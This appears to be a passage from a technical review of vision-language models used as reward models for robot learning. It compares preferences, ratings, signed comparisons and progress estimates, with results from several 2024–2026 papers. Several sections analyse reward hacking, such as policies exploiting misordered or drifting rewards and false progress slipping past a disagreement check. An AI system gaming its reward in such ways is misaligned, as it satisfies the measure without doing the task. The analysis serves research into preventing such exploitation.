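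Other text studies are more favourable to comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that pairwise judgements agree with people's judgements better than scores do, and that scoring is more vulnerable to answers built to fool the judge. The second finding favours comparisons here too, because training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its reward. But the paper also cites evidence that pairwise judges are more biased towards length and tone.

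Comparisons also introduce errors that single scores don't have. A judge may prefer whichever item comes first, or give intransitive answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues observed intransitivity in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found it in GPT-4-Turbo too, generally more often when the competing systems were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive more often than GPT-4-Turbo. When Tripathi and colleagues had a judge rank three answers at once and then replaced one of them, the judge reversed its order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

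These faults probably do more to slow learning than to make the reward exploitable. If a VLM favours the first image and the program shuffles the order, the bias favours each image about equally often, and the resulting wrong labels make the fitted utilities more alike. If the preferences among A, B and C form a perfect cycle, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same utility. Order bias is also fairly easy to reduce. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has a VLM judge pairs of robot videos in both orders and prompts it to analyse the second video before the first. It then uses the resulting preferences to correct absolute scores.

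The 35% figure does not apply to robots, since an image of a drawer has no assertive tone. But comparing images may still magnify small, irrelevant differences, which is a concern when two images show equal progress. Evidence from images is also mixed. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) summarizes a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which found that GPT-4V agreed reasonably well with people when comparing pairs but was biased and inconsistent when scoring or ranking items. *FairJudge* (2026) describes disagreement between a judge's scores and its comparisons as a common and neglected failure.

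For robot trajectories, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measured how often separately assigned scores put two attempts at the same task in the right order. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Llama 4 Scout to 82% for the best model tested, against 50% for guessing. Side-by-side judging would have to beat these numbers on the same pairs to show that asking for a comparison instead of separate scores makes a difference. Scores also changed when the instruction was reworded, and models with less stable scores tended to order pairs less accurately. If rewording had moved all scores up or down by the same amount, their order would not have changed. However, weaker models may just be worse at both scoring consistently and ordering pairs.

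### What an ordering leaves undetermined

*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a robot reward model on ordered pairs, gives a common argument for premise 3. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so their scale matters little and their order matters more. But many other changes also preserve the order, and some of those change the best policy.

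Suppose a VLM correctly orders three images: drawer closed, half open and open. In one three-step rollout, the robot pulls the drawer half open in the first step and can't open it any further. In another, it spends two steps improving its grip and then opens the drawer completely. At each step, the policy receives the utility of the current image.

| Utilities of closed, half open and open | Total for three half-open steps | Total for closed, closed, open |
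|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Both sets of utilities fit every comparison, but they give different rollouts the highest return. This is because a return is a sum, so it depends on how large the utilities are, and comparing states only shows their order.

Chance causes the same difficulty even when a comparison covers a complete outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Winning is better than playing safe, which is better than losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average if the win is 9, and +0.5 if it is 11.

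A labeller's mistakes can reveal how much rewards differ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a labeller makes mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the error rates from unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible step. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the scale of the rewards remains unknown, since doubling all of them changes no preference. In some environments, any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero then fits the data equally well. A VLM is unlikely to match either case, because it makes mistakes when a difference is hard to see, which may have little to do with how much that difference matters for the task.

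An added constant is a more practical problem. As Knox and colleagues explain, adding c to the reward of every step raises a segment's total by c times its length. This increase cancels when the segments being compared have equal length, so the comparisons can't determine c. The constant is harmless if rollouts have a fixed length, but many tasks end on success. Suppose a grid world gives a reward of -1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all the preferences unchanged, but each step now gives +1, so the best policy avoids the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the standard model, which adds up rewards within a segment, performed "catastrophically poorly" in such grid worlds without a correction. In a follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers added 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to reduce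 the problem.

RL-VLM-F compares single images, so its labels don't determine the additive constant either. Its network keeps utilities between −1 and 1, but a half-open drawer can still have a positive utility. If it does, and the episode ends on success, the robot can earn more reward by waiting than by finishing the task.

Even a reward with the correct ordering and suitable magnitudes may train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training takes longer when a reward model gives nearly the same reward to everything the current policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. In experiments with language models, they built a reward that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar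 scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. With longer training, however, progress under the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. Accurate ordering therefore does seem to help against exploitation, but a judge's comparisons offer this benefit only if they are correct.

Comparisons have another limit when one policy has to handle situations it can't distinguish. Suppose three kinds of drawer look the same to the robot. Grip A opens two of them slightly further than grip B, scoring 0.6 against 0.5, but scores 0 on the third, where B scores 1. A wins on two of the three drawers, but its average score is only 0.40, compared with 0.67 for B. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved a general version of this limit for language models in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Even with unlimited, error-free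 comparisons, the trained model can fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of available strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also proves that no algorithm using only orderings can always find the most preferred model.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

ERL-VLM, presented in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, returns to absolute judgements by having a VLM rate one image or trajectory segment at a time, usually as "bad", "average" or "good". The researchers, led by Luu, who also led the work on PLARE, argue that a comparison carries little information and roughly doubles the input. VLMs also report nonexistent differences between two failures or two successes, and discarding uncertain pairs wastes queries.

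The training loop is that of RL-VLM-F, with ratings in place of preferences. To connect rewards with ratings, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each segment and rescales the totals within a training batch so that they run from 0 to 1. It then places boundaries B₀, B₁, … between the rating classes so that the number of segments in each class matches the VLM's ratings. For a rescaled total R, the probability of class i is proportional to

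exp[−(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)].

The exponent is positive only when R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability.

Because of the rescaling, multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the loss, and neither does adding a constant to every reward when segments have equal length. So although the VLM's judgement is absolute, the learned reward has no fixed zero, just like a reward learned from comparisons.

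Ratings are hard to train on early, when nearly everything the robot does is bad. A batch may contain only one rating class, and the reward model then learns to predict that class everywhere. ERL-VLM therefore draws examples from every class for each batch and gives rare classes more weight. The researchers acknowledge that class imbalance affects comparisons less.

The VLM also gives wrong ratings. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the VLM's rating, and it grows without limit as P approaches 0. ERL-VLM replaces it with the mean absolute error, which here is 2(1 − P) and can't exceed 2. At P = 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 and the mean absolute error is 1.98, so a few badly wrong labels have less influence. Of ERL-VLM's changes to the older rating method, this one helped most. Label smoothing, a common remedy that treats every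 label as slightly uncertain, did not help.

The ERL-VLM paper compares its method with RL-VLM-F on three MetaWorld tasks and four types of household task in ALFRED, a simulator where an agent moves through rooms and handles objects. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same number of queries: 10,000 in MetaWorld and 1,500 in ALFRED. Over three runs per task, ERL-VLM beat all the baselines on six of the seven. RL-VLM-F did about as well on opening the drawer but learned almost nothing in ALFRED, where it had about 75 comparisons for each of 20 tasks.

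This is good evidence that well-handled ratings can compete with comparisons, but weaker evidence that asking for ratings works better. In ALFRED, one rating query asked for a separate rating of every step in a segment, while a comparison query produced a single preference between two segments. Much of the advantage could come from those extra labels. ERL-VLM also used a new sampling method and loss, while the main RL-VLM-F baseline kept its original training method. The researchers roughly reproduced RL-VLM-F's published results on sweeping and drawer opening, but got lower results on the ball task.

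Whether ratings carry more information than preferences also depends on how varied the ratings are. Three equally common ratings carry 1.58 bits each, against 1 bit for an evenly split preference. If 90% of the ratings are "bad" and the rest are divided equally between the other two classes, each rating carries only 0.57 bits. Adding classes did not reliably help either. Two classes worked best for sweeping and three for the drawer, while four made both worse.

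ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of trials on a real robot arm, compared with 37% using a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% using imitation alone. The experiment had no comparison-based baseline, and its policy, like PLARE's, learned only from recordings.

The ratings were 90% accurate for sweeping but only about 65% for the drawer and 67% for the ball when checked against success and failure along expert trajectories. Accuracy varied by only about four points over ten repeated trials, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency is minor. It could also mean that the VLM makes many of the same mistakes every time, which a policy can exploit.

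## Comparing the present state with the recent past

RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM query the VLM differently, but both reward the policy based on its current image. A signed comparison judges whether the present state is better or worse than an earlier state of the same rollout, so it can distinguish a drawer that is opening from one that is closing. The judgement can serve directly as the reward: +1 for better, −1 for worse and 0 for no clear difference.

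### The parts of VLM-AR3L

*VLM-AR3L* asks the VLM the same question about pairs of stored images as RL-VLM-F does. It samples 50 pairs for every 1,000 steps the agent takes and trains two models on the VLM's answers. The absolute model is the usual kind, which gives each image a utility. The relative model takes two images and outputs the probability that one is better than the other.

The relative model is a Siamese network, which applies the same image encoder to both inputs. The encoder turns each image into 128 numbers, and a small second network computes the probability from both lists. The calculation doesn't use a utility, so the network doesn't have to place all images on a single scale.

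While the policy trains, the program compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, because successive images often look too similar to judge. It makes the comparison twice, once in each order:

- p⁺ is the probability that the current image is better, with the current image first.
- p⁻ is the probability that the earlier image is better, with the earlier image first.

The relative reward is +1 if p⁺ is above 0.52 and p⁻ is below 0.48, −1 if p⁻ is above 0.52 and p⁺ is below 0.48, and 0 otherwise. If p⁺ is 0.60 and p⁻ is 0.35, the two answers agree and the robot gets +1. If p⁺ is 0.60 and p⁻ is 0.55, the network has favoured whichever image came first, and the robot gets 0. The thresholds are so close to 0.5 that the check removes contradictions but few weak judgements. The check probably also handles ties, because tied pairs in the training data are labelled as though the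 image in one fixed position had won. Two equally good images should therefore produce contradictory answers and a reward of 0.

The policy's full reward is half the absolute reward and half the relative one, with both scaled to the same range. The absolute half still depends only on the current image. The relative half ignores the size of a change, so a robot might gain reward by opening the drawer slowly and shutting it fast, even if every comparison is correct.

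### Stability during training

The main argument for the relative model is that its rewards stay stable as the robot reaches new states. Suppose the best state the robot has reached early in training is a half-open drawer, with a utility of 0.8. Later the robot opens the drawer fully. The absolute model must score the new images above the old ones, and the utility of the half-open drawer may fall to 0.2. Both values order the images correctly, but a policy trained with the 0.8 reward now receives much less for the same state. The relative model's judgement that a half-open drawer is better than a closed one does not change.

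The evidence for this is a plot of both rewards along one expert demonstration, computed with the reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. The absolute reward changed substantially between the two models, while the running total of the relative rewards changed less.

One demonstration at two moments is weak evidence, and the comparison also favours the relative model. Its reward has only three possible values, so p⁺ could fall from 0.90 to 0.55 without changing the plot, while the plot shows every shift in the absolute model's reward. Some of those shifts may be harmless, such as a constant added to every reward when rollouts have a fixed length. RL-VLM-F's relabelling at least keeps the policy from learning from a mixture of old and new rewards.

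A stable reward can still be exploited. If the VLM always mistakes the upper drawer for the middle one, a relative reward can favor opening the upper drawer as steadily as it would favor opening the middle one.

### Going round in circles

RingWorld, a small environment in the same paper, makes a stronger case. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Mark four places on the loop as on a clock face. A reward that depends only on the agent's place, and rises with every clockwise move, would need

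r(3) > r(12), r(6) > r(3), r(9) > r(6) and r(12) > r(9),

which is impossible, because the chain ends by requiring r(12) to be greater than itself. A function of two places can simply give +1 for each of the four moves. In the experiment, the agent trained on the absolute reward failed and the one trained on the relative reward learned the task.

A better VLM would not fix the absolute reward here, because no assignment of one number to each state would work. But this depends on what counts as the state. If the agent's observation included its direction of movement or its lap count, one number per state would be enough. Opening a drawer does not have this problem, because its states have a natural order from closed to open.

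Some robot tasks, such as scrubbing, stirring or turning a screw, involve repeating the same motion. Comparing two images can then show the direction of the last movement, but not how many times the robot has repeated it.

### Results in Minecraft

The researchers tested VLM-AR3L on ten tasks. Six were the RL-VLM-F tasks other than cloth folding. The other four were in the video game Minecraft, where the agent sees in first person and starts near an animal, already holding the right tool. Both methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash for their labels.

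On the six older tasks, both reached a success rate of 1.00. The Minecraft results differed:

| Minecraft task | Hand-written reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat a spider | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Milk a cow | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

VLM-AR3L was ahead of RL-VLM-F on all four, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs. RL-VLM-F's results varied widely between runs, with spreads of 0.22 to 0.38. The paper labels these spreads standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations, since other entries reach 0.47 and the standard error of three success rates can't exceed 0.33.

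The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved policy that performed best, which probably explains some of the ties. Even CLIP similarity scored 1.00 on the rope and the ball, although Wang and colleagues found that it solved only the pole task. Best-checkpoint scores are especially unhelpful for studying exploitation, because if a policy first learns the task and later finds a way to raise its reward without doing the task, the table shows only the earlier success.

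More accurate labels did not always produce better policies. Phi-3.5, a small open model, labelled 90% of test pairs correctly for both milking and shearing, compared with 78% and 80% for Gemini. But policies trained on Phi-3.5's labels had lower success rates than those trained on Gemini's, at 0.81 and 0.53. The test pairs may not have resembled the states the policies visited, or three runs may have been too few for a reliable comparison.

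In an ablation that tests comparing against subtracting more directly, the researchers replaced the relative model with the difference between two absolute scores, and the policies did worse. They explain that when individual scores are unreliable, their differences are unreliable too. This fits the algebra, since subtraction removes only the errors that both scores share. However, part of the gap may come from the form of the reward, if the subtracted scores kept small fluctuations that the two-way check would have set to 0. Leaving out that check also lowered performance, as did asking the VLM for a comparison at every step instead of training a network. The researchers suggest that training averages out some of the noise in the VLM's answers. Training a network also cut the number of queries by a factor of about 20.

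### A signed comparison as the only reward

VLM-AR3L mixes its two rewards, so its headline results don't isolate the effect of the signed comparison. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a signed comparison on its own in *Large Reward Models*. They trained three versions of the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B. The first compares the current image with an earlier one and gives +1, −1 or 0, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third judges whether the task is complete. The training labels for the first two came from the order of frames in videos, with later frames counted as better.

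They then improved a robot policy in simulation with each reward in turn:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Signed comparison | 56.6% |
| Task completion | 57.0% |
| Progress estimate | 58.9% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so the ranking could change with another run. Still, the results give no sign that a signed comparison makes a better reward than a progress estimate. The comparison model got the direction of change right in about 85% of steps, but one possible reason for its weak result is that it gives the same reward, +1, for a tiny improvement and a large one.

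Signed comparisons also go out of date quickly. To save time, Wu and colleagues queried the model once every ten steps and repeated its last answer in between. When they extended the interval to 16 steps, success with the signed comparison fell to 52.6%, below that of the starting policy, while success with the progress estimate fell only to 56.8%. A robot that was improving at the last query may since have dropped the object and still receive +1. The signed comparison was also the slowest reward, taking about 7 seconds per query against 0.4 for the progress estimate, mainly because the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

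### From signed judgements to progress

A series of signed judgements can also be combined into a progress estimate. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, had people label short intervals of robot video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. They trained a network to predict these labels and, through a second output, to recognise when the task was complete. Their method sets progress to 1 at completion and adds up the predicted changes to estimate progress at other times.

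The question is easy for people to answer. An annotator labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended. On a towel-folding task, plain imitation of the recordings succeeded in 62.1% of attempts. Giving more weight to recorded actions that made progress raised this to 78.5% with an older reward model based on subtasks, and to 92.3% with ARM. ARM with a new weighting formula reached 99.4%. The policy learned from recordings, as PLARE's did, so the experiment did not test whether a policy would exploit the reward.

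Adding up +1s and −1s treats all changes as equally large. *Robo-Dopamine*, a reward model from Tan, Chen and colleagues (December 2025), also predicts the size of each change. They trained a VLM on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video. The model receives the task description, images of the start and the goal, and images of a "before" and an "after" state from up to three cameras. It outputs a percentage between −100 and +100, which they call a hop.

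With Φ for progress, the hop from state p to state q is

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)) if progress rises,

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p) if progress falls.

A rise is measured against the distance remaining and a fall against the progress already made. To recover progress, the program starts at 0 and applies one hop after another:

Φ(new) = Φ + H(1 − Φ) for a positive hop,

Φ(new) = Φ + HΦ for a negative hop.

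If the middle drawer is 40% open and the model predicts a hop of +50%, progress rises by half of the remaining 0.6, from 0.4 to 0.7. If the drawer then slides back and the model predicts −50%, progress falls by half of 0.7 to 0.35, not 0.4, so hops of equal size and opposite sign don't cancel.

The scaling keeps progress between 0 and 1, because a positive hop can add at most the distance remaining and a negative hop can remove at most the progress already made. If the model predicted unscaled differences instead, an estimate of 0.9 followed by an overestimated gain of 0.2 would give 1.1.

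### How errors build up

The estimate can be wrong even though it stays between 0 and 1. If the drawer never moves but the model predicts a hop of +2% at every step, estimated progress after 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.64. Errors that average to zero can also distort the estimate. If the model alternates between +10% and −10% while the drawer stays shut, the estimate climbs from 0 and settles at around 0.5, because near 0 a rise adds more than a fall subtracts. To reduce such errors, Tan and colleagues included training pairs with almost no change and labelled them 0.

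They also combine three estimates of the current progress:

- the chained estimate, which applies the latest hop to the previous progress value
- the forward estimate, which is the hop from the start image to the current one
- the backward estimate, which is 1 plus the (negative) hop from the goal image to the current one

The final value is the average of the chained, forward and backward estimates. Only the chained estimate compares the present with the recent past. The forward and backward estimates compare it with fixed images, so they work like absolute progress estimates even though the model receives pairs. They limit the drift considerably. In the +2% error example, if they are correctly 0, the average never rises above about 0.01.

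Tan and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured success on three real-world tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Chained estimate only | 70.0% |
| Forward estimate only | 65.7% |
| Backward estimate only | 62.5% |
| Reward model not adapted to the task | 63.2% |
| Reward is the plain change in progress | 41.3% |

Of the three estimates, the chained one performed best on its own, which gives some support to comparing with the recent past. Averaging the three worked better than using any one of them. The full method first tunes the reward model on one human demonstration of the task. Without this step, the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones, which matters for any claim that the method is general. The largest drop came from changing how the policy was rewarded while keeping the same reward model.

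Across eight real-world tasks, the full method reached 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for a reward given only on success. Across ten simulated tasks, it led by only 1.1 points, 81.0% to 79.9%, but needed fewer rollouts.

### Checking for unfamiliar states

Tan and colleagues expected policies to reach states unlike those in the training data, where the model's progress estimates might be too high. They therefore describe an optional check meant to prevent reward hacking, based on their observation that the forward and backward estimates tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones.

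With F and B for the forward and backward estimates and M for their average, the program computes the relative disagreement D = |B − F| / M and a weight

w = exp(−αD²).

The new progress value is the average of M and the chained estimate when w is close to 1, and the previous progress value when w is close to 0.

The formula is much stricter at the start of a task than at the end. With α = 20, the value listed for one of the simulated benchmarks, a gap of 0.1 between F and B has these effects:

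| Average of the two estimates | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 |

Tan and colleagues chose this scaling because they consider precise guidance most important early on. It seems the wrong way round for preventing exploitation. Their system treats the task as complete and gives a bonus of 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95, so a policy gains most from false progress near the goal, where the check is most lenient.

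Agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, since both estimates come from the same network. If the robot opens the upper drawer by mistake and the model can't tell the drawers apart, the current image will look far from the start and close to the goal. F and B will then agree, and the error will pass the check in full. Conversely, if a robot drops an object in an unfamiliar place, the estimates may disagree, and the check will then filter out a real setback along with any false progress.

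The ablations don't test the check separately, so there is no measurement of how much exploitation it prevents. The successor paper, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), went back to the plain average of the three estimates.

### Setbacks, repetition and failures

Robo-Dopamine's progress estimates fall after some setbacks. In examples from *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), its progress curve drops sharply when a robot drops a block and stays flat or low while the robot moves without achieving anything. Tan and colleagues show a similar case in which a person moved the target during an insertion. Estimated progress fell, and the robot then realigned the block and finished the task. These examples are selected illustrations. Liang and colleagues have since assembled 1,117 videos of real robot attempts for more systematic tests.

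The original model may be inaccurate on real failures because its training examples come from successful recordings, and a negative hop is a pair of those frames in reverse order. A drawer closing looks much like a drawer opening in reverse, but a slipped grasp or an opened upper drawer may not resemble any part of a successful recording.

Repetition is a second weakness, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge with the example of scrubbing a test tube. Xu and colleagues tested it with a real robot that had to fit a block onto four pegs four times in a row. The scene looks much the same after each insertion, so the start, goal, before and after images don't show how many insertions the robot has completed. With a reward model that saw only those images, the policy made 46 of 80 insertions, about the same as the 48 it made with no progress reward. When the model also received a grid of earlier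 images from the same rollout, the policy made 67.

They addressed failures by editing images from successful recordings to show the robot handling the wrong object, closing its gripper on nothing or failing to let go. These edited images receive negative progress scores. If the original frame was 70% of the way through the task, the edited one gets −0.7, whereas the earlier model's lowest score was 0. A robot that opens the upper drawer should therefore score lower than one that has done nothing.

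How much each change helped depended on the task. On three simulated tasks, average success was 72.2% with neither change, 75.1% with the earlier images, 80.6% with the edited failures and 86.8% with both. For the repeated insertions, the edited failures added only four successes, bringing the total to 71 of 80. These figures count successes, so they don't show whether the remaining failures included fewer cases where a robot earned reward for handling the wrong object.

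## Estimating how far a task has progressed

Robo-Dopamine estimates progress from a chain of judgements about change. Most other methods directly estimate how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. This estimate is an absolute score, and it differs from the scores that failed in the RL-VLM-F experiments mainly in having anchors. 0 means the start of the task, 1 means completion, and 0.5 should mean half done in any task. How well the score works depends heavily on how a method fixes those points.

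### Shuffling the frames

A simple way to estimate progress is to give a VLM all the frames of a video in order and ask for the completion percentage of each. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that the answers then rise in a nearly straight line for almost any video, whether or not the robot is doing the task. They suspect that VLMs learn to rely on frame order because their training videos are always in order. The problem is hard to notice on a successful video because the correct percentages rise too.

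Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this cue:

1. The program reduces the video to 30 frames.
2. It shows the VLM the first frame and states that completion there is 0%.
3. It shows the frames in random order.
4. The VLM describes each frame and gives its completion percentage, one frame after another, with its earlier answers still in view.

The first frame has to stay in place because many videos make as much sense backwards as forwards. Pictures of a drawer open to five different widths could show it opening or closing, and the first frame shows which it is.

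GVL's percentages look like absolute scores, but the VLM is given the rest of the video when it assigns them. On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, the estimates no longer matched the order of the frames when the VLM was asked about each frame in a separate query.

### Value-order correlation

Nobody had labelled these videos with true progress, so Ma and colleagues measured that agreement instead. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between a model's progress estimates and elapsed time over a successful video. Suppose the robot opens the middle drawer steadily, and the estimates for five successive frames are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1. From lowest to highest, their ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, while the frames' positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With d for the difference between rank and position and n for the number of frames,

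VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

A VOC of 1 means that the estimates rise with every frame, and −1 means that they fall with every frame. VOC depends only on the ranks of the estimates, so 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 give a VOC of 1, even though the estimate for a fully open drawer is only 4%.

VOC also relies on progress rising throughout the video. If the robot opens the drawer and then pushes it shut, the correct estimates of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 have a VOC of 0. A program that ignored the images and reported the elapsed time would score 1 on this and every other video, so some later tests include an elapsed-time control. Ma and colleagues add that VOC does not suit repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring.

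### What GVL found

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the VLM, GVL's average VOC on RT-1 was 0.74, compared with −0.08 for the separate queries. The average was positive for most of the 50 robot datasets tested. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included an example, a shuffled video of the same task with the correct percentages.

A few datasets had strongly negative VOCs, such as RoboNet at −0.85. Refusals and badly formatted answers, which appear in these results as −1, are a more likely cause than poor data. Ma and colleagues take low values as a sign of poor data, and RoboNet does contain a lot of aimless motion, but that should give a VOC near 0, and the same dataset scored 0.24 with GPT-4o.

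Shuffling mattered most for failed attempts. Ma and colleagues ran simulated policies that succeeded about half the time. With shuffled frames, VOC was mostly high for successes and spread evenly over the full range for failures, but with ordered frames it was similar for both. When they counted a VOC above 0.5 as a success, they classified 71% of the attempts correctly, compared with 62% when they asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. Shuffling also made the VLM use the instruction. With shuffled frames, VOC was highest on 9 of 13 tasks when the video was paired with its own instruction, whereas with ordered frames it was high for any instruction.

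They then used the estimates to train real robots from demonstrations, giving more weight to actions after which estimated progress rose. Over ten trials per task, this weighting beat plain imitation on four tasks, tied on one and did worse on two. One of the two was opening a drawer, which succeeded 4 times with the weighting and 6 times with plain imitation. The overhead camera could not resolve how far the drawer was open, and VOC on this task was only 0.09.

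### Reading progress from the probability of a word

GVL worked with large proprietary models but poorly with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models follow the video well enough and fail at writing 30 sensible percentages. Their method therefore has the VLM write nothing. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. Before a VLM writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next word, and TOPReward uses the probability of "True":

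r(t) = log P("True" | video up to frame t, instruction).

Repeating this for longer and longer stretches of the video gives a progress curve. The table shows the average VOC on 33 robot datasets. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL are open models.

| VLM | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

On 497 successful videos from Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B reached a VOC of 0.94 with TOPReward and 0.32 with GVL. The weaker result with Gemini may come from Google's interface, which puts every prompt into a chat format. When Chen and colleagues added a chat format to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt, its VOC fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

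TOPReward shows the frames in order, so a high VOC could come from the length of the video alone. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability dropped from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the instruction, although instructions from other tasks are an easier test than telling "upper drawer" from "middle drawer". An earlier version used the probability of the instruction's own words and worked less well. The researchers think this is because an apple in the picture makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot peels it.

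The probability of "True" measures confidence that the task is complete, not how much of it is done. When the drawer is half open, the statement is false, so a perfect judge would keep the probability near 0 until the end. The curve rises gradually only because the VLM becomes less sure that the statement is false. A more capable VLM could therefore give a less useful curve. This may be why Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.86 on the researchers' benchmark, below the 8B model, although it scored slightly higher on the other datasets.

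The program rescales each video's log-probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a successful rollout has log-probabilities of −6, −3 and −0.1, and a failed one has −6, −5.9 and −5.8. After rescaling, the failed rollout scores 0, 0.5 and 1, as though the robot had finished the task. Before rescaling, the final probability of "True" is 90% for the success and 0.3% for the failure. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled numbers only for plots and for measures such as VOC. To detect success, they combine unscaled probabilities from two prompts. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this combined score ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time, compared with 73% for GVL's VOC.

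On six real tasks, weighting demonstrated actions by the score raised the average result over ten trials from 4.8 with plain imitation to 6.8. Trials earned partial credit for finished subtasks. As in the GVL experiments, the policies learned only from recordings.

### Using the clock as a label

A model can also learn to estimate progress from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or robot performing the task correctly. Each frame needs a label for training, and the easiest label to produce is the fraction of the video that has elapsed. In a video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T.

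Progress labels usually assume that later states are closer to completion, according to Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards. The label t/T also assumes that progress rises at a constant rate. The table compares this label with how far the middle drawer is actually open in three imaginary ten-second recordings.

| Elapsed time | Label t/T | Robot pauses | Robot slips and retries | Robot pushes the drawer shut |
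|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 s | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 s | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 s | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

During the pause, the same half-open drawer gets labels from 0.2 to 0.8. In the retry, a shut drawer at 6 seconds gets a higher label than a half-open one at 4 seconds. In the last recording, the shut drawer gets the label for a finished task.

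Researchers usually avoid the last case by training only on successful recordings, and many also prefer smooth ones. The labels are then roughly right, but the training data contains no examples of a drawer closing. A model that has learned to give later frames higher estimates fits this data perfectly, and it will keep raising its estimate while a policy pushes the drawer shut.

### Playing demonstrations backwards

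Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, addressed this by creating examples of setbacks from successful demonstrations. During training, their program cuts a demonstration at a random frame i and appends the preceding k frames in reverse order. The progress labels rise to i/T, where T is the number of frames in the original video, and then fall. For a ten-frame video cut after the sixth frame and rewound by three, the labels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks as if the robot grasps the cup and lets go. The program also pairs videos with instructions for unrelated tasks and labels every frame in those pairs 0.

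The reward model is a small network on top of pretrained image and language models. It was trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 MetaWorld tasks, plus a large public collection of robot videos. The researchers tested whether its average reward correctly ranked failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts of 17 other tasks. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 means the order was always right.

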